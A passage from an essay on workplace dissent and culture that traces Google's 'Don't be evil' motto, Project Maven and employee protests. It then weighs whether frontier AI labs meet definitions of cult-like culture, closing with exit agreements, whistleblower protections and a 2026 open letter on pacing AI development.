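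Employees don't condemn every gap between words and deeds. Effron, O'Connor and colleagues (2018), in *From Inconsistency to Hypocrisy*, argue that people see hypocrisy when they think someone is claiming moral credit he hasn't earned. In one experiment they describe, a politician dropped his opposition to gay marriage. Participants, even those who welcomed the change, thought him more hypocritical if he had first defended his position as a matter of tradition than if he had cited the cost of changing government systems. Employees will therefore judge a company more harshly for abandoning a policy it presented as a principle than for abandoning one it presented as a way to save money.

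### "Don't be evil"

Paul Buchheit, the engineer who created Gmail, suggested the phrase "Don't be evil" at a meeting about Google's values in about 2000. He later said he wanted a value that would be hard to remove once adopted, and that the phrase was also a jab at competitors he thought were exploiting their users. Eric Schmidt, who became chief executive in 2001, told an NPR quiz show in 2013 that he at first thought the rule was stupid. Then, he said, an engineer banged on the table in a meeting about an advertising product and called the product evil. The conversation stopped, and Google eventually dropped the product.

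When the company went public in 2004, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, put the motto in Google's *Founders' IPO Letter* to prospective shareholders. They promised to do good things for the world even at the expense of some short-term gains, and said that employees broadly shared this value. They also used it to justify keeping control, writing that Google had a responsibility to the world and that its share structure would help the company meet it. Existing holders' shares would carry ten votes each and new investors' shares only one, giving Page, Brin and Schmidt 37.6% of the votes and executives and directors as a group 61.4%. With this much control, the founders could no longer use the usual excuse for disappointing employees, that shareholders had insisted.

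Google's official mission was to organize the world's information and make it "universally accessible and useful" (*Company Overview*, 2004). Neither the mission nor the motto mentions weapons, so there was at least as much room for value expansion at Google as at Maverick.

But Google's employees had places to argue about it. At a weekly meeting called TGIF, anyone could question the founders, and employees voted on which questions to ask. They also debated company decisions on internal mailing lists. Intel's engineers argued about how to make chips, while Google's could also argue about whether the company should be doing something at all. Google's employees often aired complaints within the company on the day they arose, whereas Maverick's staff kept such complaints to themselves.

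### Project Maven

In 2017 Google took a contract on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Many employees learned of it early in 2018. They wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that Google "should not be in the business of war" and cited the motto. About a dozen people resigned.

Google replied that its software flagged images for human review and was for non-offensive uses only. The two sides largely agreed about what the software did but described it differently. Effron and colleagues suggest that people describe behavior abstractly ("the business of war") when they want to find an inconsistency and concretely ("flagging images") when they don't.

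On June 1, Google told staff it would let the contract expire in 2019. A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, along with surveillance that violated international norms, but allowed other work for the military. Employees had changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued Maven's drone footage work with other contractors. Employees at AI labs were still writing letters like this in 2026.

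During the dispute, in late April or early May, Google removed "Don't be evil" from the opening of its code of conduct. The last line still told employees to remember the motto and to speak up if they saw something wrong, though many people believe Google deleted it entirely. The company seems never to have explained the edit.

### The walkout

In October 2018 *The New York Times* reported that Google had given Andy Rubin, who created its Android software, a $90 million exit package after finding a sexual misconduct claim against him credible. Rubin denied the claim. Pichai told staff that Google had fired 48 people for sexual harassment in the previous two years, 13 of them senior, and had given none of them exit packages.

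On November 1 about 20,000 employees in some 50 cities walked out, by the organizers' estimate. They wanted a public report on harassment, action on unequal pay, an employee representative on the board and an end to forced arbitration, which kept complaints out of court. Management did not try to stop the protest, and Pichai apologized for past failures. Google stopped requiring arbitration for harassment claims within a week and for all employee disputes in 2019. It did not put an employee on the board. Two of the organizers, Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, later said their managers had retaliated against them. Google denied this, and both women left in 2019.

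### Dismissals

Google had already fired an engineer, James Damore, in 2017 over an internal memo in which he argued that biological differences partly explained why few women worked in technology. Pichai said that parts of the memo broke the code of conduct by advancing harmful stereotypes. A lawyer at the National Labor Relations Board concluded that the firing was legal.

In August 2019, Google issued guidelines that discouraged all employees from arguing about politics at work. In November it reduced TGIF to a monthly meeting about products and strategy. That month it also fired four employees who had been active in protests. Google said they had repeatedly broken data-security rules by searching for colleagues' documents and calendars, but the employees said Google was punishing them for organizing. Some of them had been looking into its work with American immigration authorities, and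 the company had recently hired a consulting firm known for opposing unions.

In 2020, labor board officials accused Google of illegally monitoring and firing workers. Google said it was confident in its decisions, and the case ended in a private settlement in 2022. In a separate lawsuit, three of the four workers argued that "Don't be evil" was part of their employment contract and that Google had fired them for obeying it. They were asking a court to treat an ideological contract as a legal one. The settlement did not decide whether they were right.

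In April 2024, Google employees protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. They occupied offices in New York and California for hours, including the office of the head of Google's cloud business, and police arrested nine. Google fired 28 people the next day and about 50 in all. It said they had obstructed colleagues' work, and that the contract did not cover classified or military work relevant to weapons. Some of those fired said they had only watched. Pichai wrote to staff that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". Page and Brin had opened their 2004 letter by saying Google was not a conventional company.

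### The weapons pledge

In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two senior executives, wrote that there was global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together to support national security. The new principles instead include commitments to human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

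People can sincerely change their minds about weapons in seven years, and the war in Ukraine gave many a reason to. But Google had stated its original limits as principles and received credit for them. If Effron and colleagues are right, even an engineer who had come to support military work might have thought the reversal hypocritical.

### Why the motto faded

Google had about 2,300 employees when it went public and about 183,000 at the end of 2024. Growth made the old arrangements harder to maintain. Pichai said in 2019 that only about a quarter of employees followed TGIF, compared with 80% a decade earlier, and that people were leaking it every time. If 1% of a 2,000-person company objects to a project, a founder can talk to all 20 of them, but at 100,000 people the same 1% is 1,000 people, enough for a petition that gets into the newspapers. Growth alone doesn't seem to explain the change,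 though. Google still gave way to its employees in 2018, when it had more than 85,000, and it was firing protesters within a year or so, after growing by only about a third.

The market pressure is more likely to have come from competition for customers than from shareholders, especially in the case of the weapons pledge. Google's founders never lost voting control, and Fortune's *Google still an unconventional company* (2014) found the company still in their hands ten years after the share sale. In 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. In 2022 it won a share, with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, of a successor contract worth up to $9 billion. A company that wants to grow in that market has an obvious reason to drop a public list of things it won't do.

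Third, managers may have stopped tolerating dissent. The timing supports this, since the new guidelines, the monthly meetings and the firings all came within about a year of the walkout. Employees had also just shown that they could cost the company a contract. But protesters changed their methods too, and few employers would put up with someone occupying an executive's office.

| Protest | Employees | Share of workforce | Result |
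|---|---|---|---|
| Maven letter, 2018 | About 4,000 signed | 5% | Google let the contract lapse |
| Walkout, 2018 | About 20,000 took part | 21% | Google ended forced arbitration |
| Nimbus sit-ins, 2024 | About 50 lost their jobs | 0.03% | Google kept the contract |

Google may therefore have been responding to the number of protesters all along. But a protest can also be small because employees are afraid. Google had laid off about 12,000 people in 2023, so its engineers had less reason than in 2018 to think they were hard to replace.

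Competition seems to best explain why Google changed what it was willing to sell, and lower tolerance of dissent probably explains why employees could no longer stop the change. Neither explains the 2018 edit to the code of conduct, which came a month before Google gave way to employees over Project Maven, but the edit may not have reflected any wider change.

### Loyalty to the mission and loyalty to the company

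By the usual measures, Google had a strong culture in 2018. Employees cared intensely about its norms and called out people who broke them, including the chief executive. Research on strong cultures suggests that such a company would be cohesive, but that year Google's employees staged the largest walkout in its history. Those who took part were loyal mainly to what they saw as the company's purpose.

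*Untangling Employee Loyalty* (Hart and Thompson, 2007) treats loyalty as an attitude in a person's mind, so an employee and her manager can both value loyalty and mean different things by it. If she is loyal to the company, she will probably keep a damaging fact quiet, but if she is loyal to the mission, she may sign a letter about it and will think the manager is the disloyal one. While the company is doing what she believes in, she works late either way, so the two kinds of loyalty are hard to tell apart.

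Employees can be loyal to a company's mission and still be wrong about what it requires. About 95% of Google's employees did not sign the Maven letter, and an employee who thought democracies need good armies could have quoted the same motto, "Don't be evil", in favor of the contract.

How well employees can use a company's values to judge its managers also depends partly on how those values are worded. SpaceX's mission is a goal to reach, so Shotwell could treat the 2022 letter as a distraction from it. "Don't be evil" limits how anyone at the company may behave, so an engineer could use it against a vice president. But it was so vague that Google could move it to the last line of a document and carry on much as before. The pledge on weapons was specific, so when Google dropped it, people could see exactly what had changed.

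## Whether frontier AI labs meet the definitions of cult-like culture

Google's employees had to interpret a vague motto broadly to apply it to military work. OpenAI and Anthropic recruit people for an openly moral purpose, which gives critics more reason to ask whether their staff are followers of a cause rather than ordinary employees. "The Cult of Anthropic", an article in The Information, reports that some researchers call Anthropic's employees "cultish".

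Nearly all the evidence is journalism, and much of it comes from anonymous people. The fullest account is a November 2026 report on Anthropic by Nitasha Tiku of *The Washington Post*, which Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes at length. Tiku interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the company, including several current and former employees. Their fear of retaliation was a good reason for anonymity, but outsiders can't tell whether they are typical. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to its share-sale prospectus, which the blogger thezvi cites in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

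Nobody seems to have published an ethnography of a frontier lab, as Kunda did of Digital, or an independent survey of lab employees about their culture. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53, but it asked how they used Claude, not whether they could contradict their managers.

Reporters have also written far more about Anthropic's culture than about those of Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta's AI division, so a lab can look less cult-like than Anthropic simply because fewer people have described it.

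### Ideology

Every lab has a mission, but that is not good evidence that its employees believe in it, however often the company mentions it. OpenAI wants artificial general intelligence to benefit all of humanity, Google DeepMind wants to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit, xAI wants to understand the universe, and Meta wants to give everyone a "personal superintelligence". Anthropic's prospectus uses the phrase "Company Purpose" 42 times in 318 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

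The *Post*'s account of Anthropic is more informative because it describes beliefs that people inside the company treat as obvious, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious. A person could want AI to be safe without accepting any of these. Like the battery chemist, an engineer who joined Anthropic to prevent accidents might find that colleagues assumed the engineer shared their views on much else, including China.

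A better test is what a company gives up for its beliefs. Anthropic lost government contracts because it refused to let the American military use its technology without restrictions, though Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* notes that its app then topped the American download charts. But in February 2026 it dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models if it couldn't guarantee adequate safety measures, and blamed competition and a lack of regulation. That November, as Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company doesn't intend to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Its employees may well be sincere, but there are limits to what the company will sacrifice for its mission.

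A 2023 list of OpenAI's core values began with "AGI focus", under which anything that didn't help with that goal was out of scope. *The Atlantic* reported that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led employees in chants of "Feel the AGI" and, at a retreat for the company's leaders, burned a wooden effigy representing a dangerous AI.

Meta is the clearest counterexample. When the researcher Tijmen Blankevoort left its AI division in 2025, he wrote to colleagues that hardly anyone there believed in its AI mission and that most people didn't know what the mission was. This is one unhappy researcher's opinion, but he signed it, and Meta has since reorganized the division. There is too little evidence about employees' beliefs at xAI and Google DeepMind to judge those labs, although DeepMind's founders were talking about human-level AI long before Google bought the company.

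A rumor has also spread that Anthropic employees worship Claude as a god. The Vietnamese news site Znews attributes it to the commentator Sean Thomas, who was describing something he had heard. No named witness has confirmed it, so it can't be used as evidence here. In 2025, some employees and fans from outside the company attended a mock funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic had retired. The funeral seems closer to Manco's duck costumes than to religion. Thinking that Claude might be conscious is also different from worshipping it, since people think octopuses might be conscious without worshipping them.

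### Indoctrination

Amodei does much of the teaching at Anthropic himself. He told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he spent a third or perhaps 40% of his time making sure the culture was good. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the talks he gives every two weeks, which employees call "Dario Vision Quests". Amodei resisted the name at first because it might suggest psychedelic drugs. He brings a three- or four-page document, speaks for an hour about anything from products to geopolitics, and takes questions. He also writes long posts on the company's internal Slack channels.

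The talks are deliberate teaching, but they take about 26 hours a year, a little over 1% of an ordinary working year. They also resemble Google's old TGIF meetings, where anyone could question the founders. Amodei says he aims to tell staff the truth, acknowledge problems and avoid "corpo speak", which is roughly what researchers who study employee silence would recommend. However, people who had dealt with Anthropic told the *Post* that its staff often repeated Amodei's positions. He may have persuaded them, or they may have agreed with him before they joined.

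The company's recent growth makes the second explanation more likely. Anthropic had about 2,500 employees early in 2026, so by September more than half its staff had worked there for less than a year. Hardly any of these newer employees could have attended more than about 20 of the talks.

Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also speak to their staff, but journalists have written little about how these labs teach newcomers what to believe. French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote in an account of his year there that ideas mostly came from below and plans changed quickly. That sounds more like Digital Equipment Corporation in its early years than like a company that teaches its staff a fixed set of beliefs.

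### Tight fit

Anthropic openly selects for shared values. Every candidate has a "culture interview", even for back-office and policy jobs. One applicant told the *Post* that the company had asked them to read Amodei's essays on the good and bad futures AI could bring. An engineer told *The Information* that recruiters often ask a candidate's former colleagues and friends about the candidate's character, and that a recruiter had told them only a small percentage of applicants got through the interview unscathed.

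A hiring manager texted one unsuccessful candidate that it was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". Tiku saw a screenshot, so the message is better evidence than most of the anonymous remarks. It shows that someone inside the company found the comparison apt, or at least funny, but not that the interview works like cult recruitment. Cults usually take in almost anyone and hide what membership involves, while Anthropic turns away most applicants and warns them about what it might ask of them.

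The bluntest example of such a warning comes from an applicant who told Axios that an interviewer had asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about giving up revenue for safety. A former employee said the questions differ because the company suggests them to interviewers but doesn't fully script them.

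Two former employees told Axios that the question hadn't previously been part of the process. Posts on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, indicate that candidates were asked it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario Amodei's sister, has said that it had a culture interview "since day one". These accounts could all be true if the company added the question to an existing interview. A recent addition would also fit what a source told Axios, that Dario had begun to doubt whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons.

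One writer on Blind said that he told an Anthropic interviewer he would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like this. Anthropic may prefer a different answer, but it also seems to want some independence. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, which summarizes an article in *Bloomberg Businessweek*, reports that the company expects candidates to think critically about Anthropic itself. A cult would be unlikely to ask that of recruits. This would be stronger evidence against the cult label if candidates could criticize the mission as well as the methods, but the reporting doesn't make clear whether they can.

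Coaching can also make the interview easier to pass. Salaries at Anthropic reach $850,000 before stock, and some applicants spend an average of $4,600 on anonymous coaching from current Anthropic and OpenAI employees. Suppose 30% of applicants would truly accept a stock price of zero, and interviewers pass 80% of them. If interviewers also pass 10% of the other applicants, 77% of those who pass are sincere. If coaching raises that 10% to 50%, the sincere share falls to 41%. A company can therefore ask every applicant about the mission and still hire many people who mainly want the money.

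OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all say they want people who care about their goals, but nobody has described a comparable test of belief at any of them. In 2025, Zuckerberg personally approached recruits for Meta's new AI team and reportedly offered packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei said Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought". He refused to match its offers because he thought it would be unfair to pay one engineer ten times as much as an equally good colleague.

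### Elitism

Anthropic's staff call themselves "Ants", but such nicknames are common, as with Google's "Googlers". Stronger evidence of elitism is the belief, described by the *Post*'s sources, that Anthropic and Amodei know what is best for the world. One former employee summarized the reasoning as "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power". This could excuse almost any expansion, and similar reasoning could have excused the engineer who hid the defibrillator defect. The former employee was mocking the idea, though, and people who have left may describe it more crudely than those who hold it.

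Altman made a similar appeal when Meta was hiring away OpenAI's researchers in the summer of 2025. According to *Wired*, he wrote to staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" and that OpenAI's stock had much more room to rise than Meta's. The second point is a financial incentive, which somewhat weakens the appeal to mission.

An engineer who joined Anthropic in 2021 told the *Post* that people valued him more because he worked there. Employees of any admired company could say the same, and outsiders give them that status regardless of what management does. Elitism matters more when it leads people to dismiss outside criticism, and no one has measured whether employees of any lab do this more than people in other prestigious professions, such as surgeons.

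### Revered leaders

An investor in Anthropic said that Amodei was more like a religious leader than a chief executive, according to a feature in The Information that 凤凰网 published in Chinese translation as *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). Amodei rarely takes advice from outside his inner circle, according to the feature, and some investors complained that he ignored even experienced technology executives. When a director suggested a publicity campaign about AI's benefits, such as new drugs, he immediately refused because he thought the matter too serious. The company later ran a television advertisement that opened with a row of gravestones.

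*硅谷万亿AI帝国CEO，竟是双面"末日教主"！* (2026), a summary on the same Chinese site, 凤凰网, quotes an employee who said that Altman could see the future. That is close to what Weber meant by charisma, but it is a single remark, translated twice. Other employees make fun of Altman, and some joke that the company suffers from "Sama Derangement Syndrome", an obsessive distrust of him. Such jokes don't rule out a strong culture, however, since Digital's engineers also joked about theirs.

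Weber would also have looked at how much depends on the leader personally. Amodei leaves pay, reorganizations and most daily management to his sister. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the seven founders together control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and they lose it after a transition period if fewer than three of them remain. A trust whose five members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the directors. Neumann could replace WeWork's board by himself, whereas Amodei would need the support of at least some of his fellow founders and would still face directors he hadn't chosen.

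Anthropic gives employees special shares that carry votes on a few matters, almost entirely in proportion to how much stock they have pledged to charity. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Tying votes to pledges favors employees with less money at stake, which could protect the mission from greed. It also favors the most devoted employees, who may be the least likely to oppose the founders.

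Musk has a well-documented following outside his companies, but there is little evidence about how xAI's staff regard him. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which gives employees an ordinary reason to respect his judgment. Zuckerberg controls Meta through his voting shares, and Blankevoort's letter doesn't describe employees as being in awe of anyone.

### Altman's dismissal and return

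The most cited evidence of devotion to a lab's leader is the OpenAI staff's response to Altman's dismissal in November 2023. The board dismissed him on Friday, November 17, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave no examples. By Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. By the most common count, 738 of about 770 employees eventually signed, or 96%. They included Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal and now said he regretted it. Altman was back by the following Wednesday, with a mostly new board.

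Employees had a lot of money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year, and those shares might have become worthless if the company fell apart. Microsoft had also promised to match the pay of anyone who came over, so the threat to leave was fairly safe to make. Employees therefore had reason to sign whether or not they were devoted to Altman.

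Colleagues could see who had signed the letter, as in a vote by show of hands. *Business Insider* later quoted employees who said they had felt pressure to sign and that few people actually wanted to work for Microsoft.

People could also have signed out of good sense. If a board fires a successful chief executive and won't say why, a cautious employee might reasonably side with the manager she knows. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down and that Altman's conduct had not made his dismissal necessary. In May 2024, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed him, said he had repeatedly lied to the board.

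Researchers could try to separate loyalty from self-interest by comparing employees who held large amounts of stock with those who had joined too recently to own any. If both groups signed the letter calling for Altman's return at the same rate, money would explain less than skeptics think. Nobody has published that comparison. Later departures suggest that senior people's loyalty was limited, since Sutskever and Altman's brief replacement, Mira Murati, both left within a year and started rival companies.

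### All-consuming work

The most extreme figure for working hours comes from xAI. Mike Liberatore, its chief financial officer for about three months in 2025, wrote on LinkedIn that he had worked more than 120 hours a week and was in the office seven days a week. This would leave less than seven hours a day for sleeping, eating and traveling, so he was probably counting every hour he spent in the building. xAI made the same demands as Musk's other companies, one of which, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026.

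| Lab | Hours reported per week | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | More than 120 | A former executive's own post |
| OpenAI | About 80 for many staff | *Wired*, June 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 60 recommended | A memo by Sergey Brin to staff working on Google's Gemini models, February 2025 |
| Anthropic | No company-wide figure | |
| Meta | No company-wide figure | |

These numbers aren't comparable, since one is for a single executive, another is a rough impression of many employees, and the third is a founder's recommendation. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2025 that some top AI researchers were working 80 to 100 hours a week, but people who talk to reporters about their hours are unlikely to be the ones who work normal hours.

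French-Owen's team at OpenAI built Codex, a programming tool, in seven weeks. He worked until eleven or midnight on most nights and came in at weekends, and he remembered the experience fondly. The bankers Michel studied also felt that their first years went well, but their health broke down from about the fourth year. The rush to hire at AI labs began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the first large group of recruits is only now reaching that point. If lab work affects people as banking did, journalists would have reported little of the harm so far.

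### Isolation

No lab cuts its employees off from their families, and none has built a town, but secrecy limits what employees can talk about. French-Owen found OpenAI so secretive that he couldn't tell people in detail what he was working on. One former employee told the *Post* that Anthropic had investigated a leak of Amodei's views on taking money from the Middle East and had fired the person it held responsible. Anthropic declined to comment on the *Post*'s findings. Apple has fired people for leaks for decades, and few people would call it a cult on this ground alone.

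An employee's social circle may matter more than any rule. Former employees told the *Post* that Anthropic attracted many people from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has worried about dangerous AI for years. Some of these employees probably hear much the same opinions from their friends and housemates as from their colleagues. If a company recruits from its employees' own social world, it is harder for Willmott's critics to argue that workers get rival values from home. Anthropic also invites scholars, think-tank researchers and journalists to private discussions, and they could bring in rival opinions. However, Arpit Gupta, an economist who attended a two-day event, had the impression that the company was unhappy with public discussion of AI and wanted to change it.

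### Retention and the cost of leaving

Staff might stay at a company because they believe in it or because it traps them, so retention figures need careful interpretation. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, calculated that 80% of employees were still at Anthropic two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic's lead over DeepMind is too small to be meaningful. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the Anthropic figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was tiny. If it covers 150 people, three more departures would have erased the difference.

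Other figures compare hiring with departures, including the firm Zeki's for research and advanced engineering staff (Fortune, 2026) and SignalFire's for engineers (Mint, *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*).

| Lab | Hires per departure, 2025 (Zeki) | Engineers hired per engineer lost (SignalFire) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2.68 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2.18 |
| Meta | 3 | 2.07 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 1.17 |

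The two firms rank the labs in the same order, but their figures for Anthropic differ eightfold, presumably because they count different people over different periods. Both measures also depend heavily on growth. If two labs each have 1,000 employees and lose 100 in a year, employees are equally likely to leave either, but a lab that hires 2,200 has a ratio of 22 and one that hires 200 has a ratio of 2. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in 2023 to about 2, which might mean that more people left, that it hired fewer, or both.

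SignalFire also looked at moves between labs and found that engineers favored Anthropic over OpenAI by about eight to one, and over DeepMind by almost 11 to one. Michael Shamos, who teaches computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mint that such preferences are partly cyclical, because people want to work for whichever company has the best model at the time.

All seven of Anthropic's founders are still there, and Búsqueda's *Dario Amodei, líder de Anthropic*, a Spanish version of a *Financial Times* interview, says the same of its 17 longest-serving employees. Only three of OpenAI's 11 founders remained by late 2024. The tech site TensorFeed says that none of the 11 people who founded xAI with Musk was still there in April 2026. TensorFeed is a weak source, but news outlets had reported many of the individual departures. If its count is right, xAI has the most demanding hours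 and the lowest founder retention of the five labs. Its founders seem to have had no trouble leaving, unlike members of a cult.

Leaving a lab is expensive mainly because of stock. *The Wall Street Journal* put OpenAI's average stock pay at about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, and people who resign give up their unvested shares. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also put vested shares at risk. Google DeepMind reportedly holds some British staff to noncompete clauses of up to a year, on full pay. On the other hand, a good researcher can usually find a job at a rival lab within weeks, and anyone who has sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford not to work. Few people who leave religious sects have either option. For employees who believe in a lab's mission, the larger loss may be giving up what they consider the most important work in the world, and changing a contract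 can't reduce that loss.

### Which definitions the labs meet

In the table, "partly" means the feature is present in a mild or incomplete form. For isolation, it covers secrecy or a remote site that limits contact with outsiders. An asterisk marks a judgment that rests mainly on anonymous sources or one person's account.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta | Apple | SpaceX | Theranos |
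|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fervent ideology | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No* | Partly* | Yes | Yes* |
| Indoctrination | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Unknown | Partly* |
| Tight fit | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Elitism | Partly | Yes* | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes* | Unknown | Unknown |
| Revered leader | Partly | Partly* | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, under Jobs | Partly | Yes |
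| All-consuming work | Yes* | Partly* | Partly | Yes* | Unknown | Partly | Yes | Unknown |
| Isolation | Partly* | Partly* | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly* | Partly | Partly |
| High cost of leaving | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic meets Collins and Porras's definition, which requires the first four features, and is the only lab with evidence for all four. Collins and Porras would have considered this a strength. OpenAI has the ideology and some of the elitism, but its hiring and training are too poorly documented to say more. Meta doesn't meet the criteria for ideology or fit, and DeepMind and xAI can't be classified yet.

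The critics' definition adds a revered leader and punished dissent. Anthropic and OpenAI have revered leaders to some extent. Whether they punish dissent depends on how they treat employees who object, and the evidence for that is each lab's resignations, letters and exit agreements. The American Family Foundation's definition is stricter because it requires manipulation or coercion to members' detriment. OpenAI's old exit agreements seem to be the closest any lab has come to meeting it. Asking people about the stock going to zero is nearly the opposite of deception, because it openly raises a financial risk.

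xAI comes closest to Coser's definition of a greedy institution if working hours are the only measure, followed by OpenAI. But greedy institutions also demand undivided loyalty, and it isn't clear that xAI demands anything beyond time. No lab is a total institution, because employees go home after work.

### Measurements that would settle the doubtful cells

Chatman's sorting method would show how much staff at each lab agree on norms and which norms they hold intensely. The sample would have to include recruiters, lawyers and data-center staff, because researchers are the most likely to share the founders' ideas.

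Surveying recruits before their first day and again a year later could show whether a lab teaches its beliefs or hires people who already have them. If 80% thought before they started that the United States should limit China's AI, and 82% thought so a year later, the lab mostly hired people who already agreed. If the figure rose from 40% to 80%, the lab probably persuaded them, unless people with the same jobs at other labs had changed their minds too.

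An experiment could measure employees' reverence for a lab's chief executive. Researchers would show employees a proposal, such as delaying a model by three months, and tell half of them that it came from the chief executive and the other half that it came from an unnamed colleague. If 70% of the first group and 45% of the second approved, the 25-point difference would be the effect of attributing the proposal to the chief executive. Some of that effect would be reasonable deference to someone who knows more, so researchers would have to run the same test at an ordinary company for comparison.

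The labs already have data on hours and departures. Building and login records would show how late people work. Departure rates by length of service would be a better measure than hires per departure, which can look better merely because a lab is growing. Employees' answers about belief and fear would be unreliable if the company collected them. A lab that wanted to respond to the charge of being cult-like could let an ethnographer study it, as Digital did.

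## Dissent and judgment inside frontier AI labs

In 2026, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly said that AI might kill everyone, and most of them kept their jobs, which critics of cult-like companies would not expect. Two years earlier, OpenAI's exit papers threatened even former employees with large financial losses for much milder remarks.

### Exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, meaning stock they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He expected this to cost him about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

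Altman said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. *Vox* then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their equity and released most of them from the promise.

A company can get people to sign an agreement by making a threat it never carries out. The agreements also meant that former employees' silence didn't show whether they agreed with the company, because OpenAI had power over their savings.

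Anthropic's terms were milder. Co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed in July 2024 that the company had put non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied them to vested equity, was removing them because they conflicted with its mission, and would not enforce the old ones against anyone with safety concerns. Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) described his months at the company in 2022 and 2023. He chose emotionally intense moments partly because sharing them didn't breach the spirit of what he had signed.

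### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked the labs to drop non-disparagement terms that barred criticism about risk, to let staff report concerns anonymously to directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something illegal, and that many of the risks that worried them didn't involve breaking the law.

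A California law in force since January 2026 partly fills this gap. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, if they reasonably believe that their lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

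The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act, but not to journalists or nonprofit auditors. It also doesn't cover a recruiter or a data-center engineer who notices a danger, although general whistleblower law would protect them if they reported a crime. European whistleblower protection was due to extend to breaches of the EU's AI Act in August 2026. The United States seems to have no comparable federal law.

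### Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, said that society might need the option of buying time to deal with AI's risks, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who coined this use of "pacing", put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all frontier lab employees, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. If she was right, the share was larger than the 5% of Google's workforce that had signed the Maven letter. But the signatories also included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports. Employees needed little courage to sign a letter that their leaders had also signed, so it is better evidence that they were worried than that they felt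 free to contradict their managers.

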